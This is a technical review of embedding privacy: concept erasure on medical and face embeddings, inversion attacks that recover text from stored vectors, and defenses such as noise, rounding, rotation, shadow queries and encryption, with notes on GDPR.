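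Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) relied on such a comparison in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*. Their encoder compresses face photos for transmission so that the receiver can detect smiles, and they fit a separate LEACE projection for each task answer during training. Their attacker identified sex correctly 54.8% of the time, less than the 58.0% possible from the smile label alone, and they concluded that the vectors reveal no more about sex than the smile prediction does. But accuracy was also below 58.0% for an encoder with no privacy protection, at 56.9%. Another attacker who saw only the predicted answer was right 57.4% of the time. Anyone with the vector and the classifier could compute that prediction, so the attack at 54.8% missed information available from the vector.

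He and colleagues recommend testing neural attackers within each diagnosis group and reporting each group's results separately, since an average can hide a leak in one group.

Some defenses can make the leak worse. *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues, 2023) uses each patient's recorded attributes to subtract the part of the embedding that those attributes predict linearly. On Google's published chest X-ray embeddings, this lowered a linear model's AUROC for sex from 0.979 to 0.507. But when He and colleagues applied the method to tubes, the neural attacker's AUROC within a diagnosis rose from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO and from 0.803 to 0.946 for BiomedCLIP.

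The method subtracts the whole average difference between patients with and without a tube, including the part caused by the collapsed lung. It therefore overcorrects among patients with the same diagnosis, creating a new difference between those with a tube and those without. LEACE can't add tube information this way because it applies the same formula to every embedding without using the patient's tube status. The problem may be smaller for sex, which is probably less closely tied to most diagnoses than a tube is to a collapsed lung.

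### Eighty-five pairs of face attributes

One pair of medical labels can't show how the results depend on the strength of the association, so He and colleagues repeated the experiment on 161,840 CelebA photos with 85 pairs of attributes. In each pair, one attribute served as the task and the other as the secret. The associations ranged from none to β = 0.68, for smiling and high cheekbones. The four encoders were CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE.

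LEACE did little to stop neural attackers here. After LEACE, their AUROC for the secret among people with the same task answer averaged between 0.86 and 0.90, depending on the encoder. They kept 92% to 97% of their original advantage over chance, which implies AUROCs of roughly 0.89 to 0.92 before erasure. TC-LEACE lowered the AUROC by less than 0.01 more. For CLIP, a linear attacker who knew the task answer reached an AUROC of 0.58 after LEACE.

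The erasers also did less damage than on the X-rays, because most of the pairs were only weakly associated. LEACE lowered the linear task model's AUROC by less than 0.02 on average, mostly in comparisons between people with different values of the secret. In the most strongly associated third of the pairs, AUROC on these comparisons fell by 0.031 to 0.039, and TC-LEACE prevented about two thirds of that loss. In the most weakly associated third, TC-LEACE did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes two directions instead of one. Across all 85 pairs, its advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. TC-LEACE is therefore worth the extra labels mainly when the task and the secret are strongly associated.

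### What erasure needs and leaves open

TC-LEACE needs enough examples of every combination of diagnosis and attribute. CANDID-PTX has only 170 X-rays with a tube but no collapsed lung, and each time He and colleagues computed the eraser, they had about 100 of these, which is few for embeddings of 768 numbers. This probably explains why the linear attacker did slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE.

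For a one-time release, a hospital could compute the eraser on the same embeddings it plans to publish. He and colleagues tried this in a follow-up analysis. With TC-LEACE on RAD-DINO embeddings, the linear attacker fell to chance in both diagnosis groups, and the neural attacker reached 0.655, compared with 0.740 for LEACE computed the same way. This is the best evidence that TC-LEACE can also improve privacy, but they did not measure diagnostic accuracy in this setting, and the guarantee would not cover patients added later.

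Like TEMPER and the identity projection for image encoders, both erasers protect only the attributes someone has specified. Erasing more attributes removes more directions from the embeddings, and TC-LEACE would need labeled examples of each attribute within every diagnosis.

Neural attackers are the most serious gap. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can block every nonlinear attacker without damaging the embedding, unless they know in detail how the data arose. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that after the best earlier methods, nonlinear attackers could still identify race or gender in text embeddings with an accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their method, Obliviator, brings these attackers close to chance by penalizing a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relationships.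 It reduces task accuracy more when the attribute and the task are more closely associated. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to biased sampling, but He and colleagues' proof suggests the simpler explanation that erasing the attribute across the whole population also has to cancel more of the task signal.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reduces this loss by training two networks together. One produces the erased embedding, and the other rebuilds the original from that embedding plus the attribute. A penalty pushes the erased embedding toward independence from the attribute. On biographies, nonlinear attackers identified gender about 56% of the time, close to chance, while a classifier still predicted profession with about 74% accuracy. With Obliviator, profession accuracy was 56% to 61% at the same level of protection.

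Simai and colleagues' guarantee assumes that everything else in the embedding is independent of the erased attribute, which is false for tubes and collapsed lungs. Their method and Obliviator also seek independence across all patients, so erasing the attribute still conflicts with preserving the diagnosis. A nonlinear eraser that worked within each diagnosis would avoid this conflict, and Parikh and colleagues' census results suggest that it could do so with little loss of accuracy. For hospitals that need protection from neural attackers now, He and colleagues, who did not build such an eraser, recommend access restrictions and data use agreements.

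## Protecting stored vectors with noise, rounding or encryption

A company that can't retrain its encoder can still add noise to its vectors, round them or encrypt them before storing them. These methods work with any encoder and with vectors the company already has, so minimal training is worth the extra work only if it offers better protection.

### Adding random noise

Morris and colleagues tested the simplest disguise, adding a small random number to every entry of the vector:

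φ_noisy(x) = φ(x) + λε,

where φ(x) is the original vector, the entries of ε are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1, and λ sets the strength of the noise. They embedded 32-token texts with GTR-base and attacked them with ten rounds of vec2text, which repeatedly corrects a guessed text by comparing its vector with the stolen one. They measured search quality by NDCG@10, which ranges from 0, if the first ten results include nothing relevant, to 1, if the ranking is ideal.

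| Noise, λ | Search quality (NDCG@10) | Reconstruction (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text reports that search still worked at a noise level of 0.1, but the appendix shows that those results came from a noise level of 0.001.

Noise of 0.01 per number hurts the attacker much more than the search engine. Most of the errors cancel out when the search engine multiplies the document's vector by the query's, so for a query vector of length one the score changes by only about 0.01. Vec2text depends on the position of the whole vector, which the noise moves by about 0.28 across 768 numbers. Two vectors of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are only 0.14 apart, so the noise hides the small differences that guide Vec2text's last corrections.

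However, Morris and colleagues trained their inverter only on clean vectors. They warned that training on noisy ones might help an attacker, and that a low BLEU score doesn't rule out coarser inferences, such as which area of medicine a note concerns.

### Rounding the numbers

Many databases already round vectors to save space. Seputis and colleagues tested whether rounding also protects text. They rescaled each vector so that its largest entry became 127, then rounded every entry to a whole number, which takes up 8 bits instead of 32. They reversed the scaling before searching or attacking the vectors.

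| Texts | Search quality, before | Search quality, after | BLEU, before | BLEU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna, arguments | 0.281 | 0.281 | 59.1 | 19.0 |
| NFCorpus, medical texts | 0.246 | 0.245 | 63.1 | 20.7 |
| SciFact, scientific abstracts | 0.261 | 0.256 | 56.6 | 24.2 |
| FiQA, financial posts | 0.207 | 0.206 | 38.5 | 16.0 |
| Quora, short questions | 0.844 | 0.844 | 35.9 | 27.3 |

Rounding needs no tuning and barely reduces search quality, but the protection may not last. Seputis and colleagues used an inverter trained on unrounded vectors, and they acknowledge that an attacker could train one on rounded vectors or try to restore the lost detail. A 32-token text needs at most about 480 bits, while a vector of 768 numbers can hold 6,144 bits at 8 bits per number and 768 bits even at one bit per number.

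The drop is also surprisingly large. Rounding changes each number by at most 1/254 of the vector's largest entry. Unless a vector contains extreme values, that change is less than 0.001, and random noise of that size barely affected vec2text in the 2023 test. Someone should repeat the experiment with a retrained inverter before a company relies on rounding.

### Removing the noise again

*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) shows how much an adaptive attacker can recover from noisy vectors. The paper assumes that the attacker never sees a clean vector, because even the encoder's answers to the attacker's own queries contain fresh noise. This hampers vec2text because both the stolen vector and the vector of each guess are noisy, so the difference between them contains about 0.39 of noise instead of 0.28.

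Their method, DAEI, first trains a network h to turn a noisy vector y into an estimate of the clean one. Ideally, training would minimize the distance to the clean vector, which the attacker doesn't have. But the statistician Charles Stein showed in 1981 that, for noise of this kind, one can estimate the squared distance without it:

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ².

Here σ is the strength of the noise (λ in the earlier formula) and d is the number of entries. The divergence, div h(y), adds up how strongly each output entry responds to the matching input entry. A network that returned its input unchanged would make the first term zero but have a divergence of d. The total would then be dσ², the average squared error of the noisy vector. To get a lower total, the network has to learn where real embeddings tend to lie.

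The attacker can estimate σ to within about 1% by embedding one text ten times. They then train the denoiser and a vec2text-style inverter together, and denoise both the stolen vector and the vector of every guess. The table shows results out of 100 for noise of 0.01, on new texts from the three collections used in training.

| Attack | GTR-base, BLEU | GTR-base, token F1 | GTE-base, BLEU | GTE-base, token F1 |
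|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2text on clean vectors | 62.5 | 87 | 43.9 | 76 |
| Vec2text trained on clean vectors, used on noisy ones | 13.5 | 50 | 8.5 | 32 |
| Vec2text trained on noisy vectors | 19.2 | 58 | 12.5 | 40 |
| DAEI on noisy vectors | 48.8 | 77 | 31.5 | 63 |

DAEI recovered more than 70% of the BLEU score that vec2text reached on vectors without noise. It did about as well on medical exam questions, which it had not trained on. It reached a BLEU of only 8 on news articles, where vec2text reached only 10 on clean vectors. Wang and colleagues did not count recovered names or exact matches.

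Zhang and colleagues had reported that their search method, ZSinvert, also tolerates noise of up to 0.01. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it found texts with vectors similar to the original's but few of the original words, with a token F1 of 15 for GTR-base.

Doubling the noise to 0.02 did not stop DAEI, which still reached a BLEU of 39.7 without retraining. In a separate test on SciFact, Feng and colleagues found that this much noise lowers search quality by 15%. Many attackers would also be in a stronger position than Wang and colleagues assume, because anyone can download GTR-base, embed texts without noise, add the noise themselves, and train a denoiser on the matching pairs of clean and noisy vectors.

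### Calibrated noise for chosen words

Differential privacy offers a way to choose the amount of noise based on a guarantee instead of on one attack's failure. The local version described earlier requires every text to produce almost the same range of outputs, which would make search useless. Metric differential privacy relaxes this for texts with distant vectors. For any two original vectors x and x′ and any released vector z, it requires

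P(z | x) ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) × P(z | x′),

where d is the distance between the two originals. With ε = 10, two vectors that are 0.1 apart can differ by a factor of at most 2.7 in how likely they are to produce a given output. For two unrelated texts whose vectors have length one and lie at right angles, the permitted factor is more than a million. So this setting may hide small differences in wording, but it guarantees almost nothing about the topic.

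The standard way to meet this condition is to add Laplace noise, where a noise vector z has probability density proportional to exp(−ε‖z‖) and all directions are equally likely. Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* that this wastes noise on harmless information. In their method, SPARSE, the owner lists words to protect, such as names or diseases. SPARSE embeds sentences that contain these words, then the same sentences with the words deleted. It trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart using as few of the vector's entries as possible, and adds most of the noise to those entries.

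Tsai and colleagues trained attackers on the noisy vectors from each defense, which is a fairer test than using attackers trained on clean vectors. The table shows the percentage of sensitive words the attackers recovered from STS12, a collection of sentence pairs. Utility is the correlation, times 100, between the vectors' similarities and human ratings of how similar the sentences are.

| Protection | Leakage, vec2text | Leakage, word predictor | Utility |
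|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 53.2 | 74.3 |
| Laplace noise, ε = 10 | 22.3 | 32.7 | 60.7 |
| SPARSE, ε = 10 | 19.3 | 29.6 | 65.3 |
| Laplace noise, ε = 5 | 7.4 | 19.4 | 29.3 |
| SPARSE, ε = 5 | 4.3 | 17.6 | 34.1 |

The word predictor is a small network that only predicts which words occur in the text. It is weaker than vec2text on clean vectors but stronger on noisy ones. The paper's main result for ε = 10, a leakage of 19.3%, therefore understates what an attacker can learn. At ε = 20, SPARSE preserved nearly all the utility, but vec2text recovered 37.0% of the sensitive words.

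SPARSE did better on hospital notes, where it cut leakage of words for the patient's sex from 88% to 28% at ε = 10, compared with 43% for Laplace noise. But on another set of sentence pairs, it leaked more than Laplace noise at ε = 20 and above. Like concept erasure, it mainly protects what the owner has listed. When the researchers protected one city name, leakage of that name fell by 70%, but leakage of unrelated words fell by only 15%.

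The results compare two ways of distributing noise, but they don't establish the stated privacy guarantee. For 768 numbers and ε = 10, the formula for Laplace noise gives an average noise vector about 77 units long, which would overwhelm an embedding of length one. The measured utility is far too high for that much noise, so the tests must have used either weaker noise than the formula requires or much longer embeddings. With longer embeddings, the guarantee would permit much larger differences between texts. SPARSE's own guarantee is weaker still for information stored in entries that the classifier ignored, because those entries receive almost no noise.

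### Secret transformations

Noise makes search less accurate, but a secret change of coordinates can preserve accuracy. In 2024, Zhuang and colleagues proposed multiplying all vectors by a secret number, which leaves the ranking of documents unchanged. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* that an attacker can undo this by rescaling every vector to length one.

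A secret rotation is harder to undo. If Q is a rotation matrix, then

(Qx)·(Qy) = x·y

for any two vectors, so a company can rotate its documents and queries and get exactly the same search results. Someone who steals the rotated vectors can't feed them directly to an inverter trained for the original encoder.

Rotating the stored vectors preserves every similarity between them, so it also preserves what an attacker can learn from similarities, such as which records belong to the same person. An attacker who can query the encoder and knows the texts behind 768 of the stolen vectors can normally recover a 768-dimensional rotation exactly with ordinary least squares, much as ALGEN fits a translation between encoders. The attacker can then reverse the rotation and run vec2text on the original vectors. Mini-vec2vec has matched vectors from different encoders without any known texts, and a rotated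 copy of a public encoder should be easier to match because its distances are identical to the original's.

### Storing questions in place of documents

SHAQ, a defense that Feng and colleagues published in September 2026, stores vectors of queries that a document would answer instead of a vector of the document itself. A language model writes ten varied questions or search phrases for each document. The company embeds these "shadow queries", shuffles them among those of other documents, and records which document each belongs to. A user's search finds a document if it resembles one of that document's ten queries.

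On samples from ten search collections, the change in NDCG@10 ranged from a loss of 0.075 to a gain of 0.038. The method requires a language-model call for every document and ten times as many vectors to store and search.

The researchers inverted the stored vectors with vec2text and compared the output with the original documents, each cut to 32 tokens, using ROUGE-1, which scores overlapping words out of 100. Averages for the ten collections ranged from 69 to 98 without protection, from 36 to 44 with noise of 0.01, and from 21 to 33 with SHAQ. They also tried an adaptive attack, which gathers the ten stored vectors most likely to belong to one document, inverts each, and uses a language model to piece the document together. This attack scored between 21 and 45.

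These scores may greatly understate the leak. The shadow queries together contained, on average, 48% to 80% of a document's words, depending on the collection, so an attacker who recovered them all would learn much more than the adaptive attack did. The queries are also short, which normally makes text easier to invert, but the inverter was trained on 32-token passages and would probably do better if trained on questions. Even a single question can reveal sensitive information without the document, for example if one of a law firm's shadow queries asks about a named client's HIV status. Feng and colleagues did not measure how many names or other sensitive details their attacks recovered.

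### Searching encrypted vectors

Ordinary encryption protects vectors on a stolen disk, but a search server normally has to decrypt them before comparing them, so intruders with administrative access, like those at Qdrant Cloud, may be able to read them.

Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting a server calculate with numbers it can't read. The owner encrypts the vectors and keeps the key. To score a document, the server multiplies and adds the encrypted entries, and only the owner can decrypt the resulting similarity score. The protection depends on the owner's key staying secret and on certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, being hard to solve. Training an inverter on more examples doesn't help it break the encryption, and the owner doesn't need to list which attributes are sensitive.

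The main drawbacks of comparing encrypted vectors are lower speed and greater storage. Vishnu Boddeti's *Secure Face Matching Using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2018) reported 0.01 seconds per comparison and 16 kilobytes per face template of 512 numbers, about eight times the unencrypted size, with minimal loss of accuracy. That is fast enough for a passport gate that checks one person against one template. At the same rate, comparing a face with a million templates one at a time would take almost three hours. Ordinary vector databases save time by examining only a small part of the collection. An encrypted search that does the same can reveal to the server which part it examined, unless further cryptography hides this.

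Tiptoe, a search engine that Henzinger, Dauterman and colleagues presented in 2023, uses encryption at a larger scale. It searched 360 million web pages in 2.7 seconds, using 45 servers and about 57 megabytes of traffic per query. On a standard test, the best result appeared at position 7.7 on average, compared with 2.3 for a leading unencrypted search method. Tiptoe encrypts only the query, and its servers can read the page vectors, so it would hide what a law firm's lawyers search for but not the firm's documents.

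Encryption also can't help when the recipient might be the attacker. A hospital that gives researchers embeddings to train their own classifiers usually has to let them read the numbers. It then has to protect the data by changing what the vectors contain or controlling what the researchers do with them.

### Access, deletion and the law

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for software developers, included "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The entry lists embedding inversion, leaks between users who share a database, and documents planted to manipulate a chatbot's answers. It recommends fine-grained access controls, strict separation of users' data, and detailed logs of what the system retrieves. More complete logs would have helped Qdrant find out what its intruders copied.

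Zhang and colleagues argue that companies should treat leaked embeddings as leaked documents. Deleting a document should therefore also mean deleting its vectors, including copies in caches and backups. Deletion limits what a future thief can take, and unlike noise or rounding, it doesn't depend on which attack the thief uses.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a person whom someone could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. It does not mention embeddings, but the European Data Protection Board's guidelines list three risks that apply to them: isolating a person's data, linking it and drawing inferences from it. Researchers have done all three with unprotected embeddings. A vector computed from a text about a named client will therefore usually be personal data for the law firm that holds the text. If so, the firm needs a legal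 basis for keeping the vector, and the client's right to erasure can extend to it. A face template used to identify someone also counts as biometric data, which has stricter rules.

Whether a vector counts as personal data may depend on who holds it. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU's authority for failing banks. It held that data with names replaced by codes is not automatically personal data for every recipient, because the answer depends on whether the recipient could reasonably identify the people concerned. The case did not involve embeddings, but by the same reasoning, a hosting company that can query the encoder and run a public inverter would find it hard to claim that its customers' vectors are anonymous. A host with vectors from a secret encoder has a better argument,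 though that argument weakens as translation attacks improve.

The choice of protection also affects whether a company has to tell people about a breach. The GDPR normally requires this if the breach puts them at high risk, but it makes an exception for data that is unintelligible to the thief, such as encrypted data. Vectors encrypted with a key the thief doesn't have should qualify, but vectors with noise of 0.01 probably would not, now that DAEI can recover most of the words in short texts.
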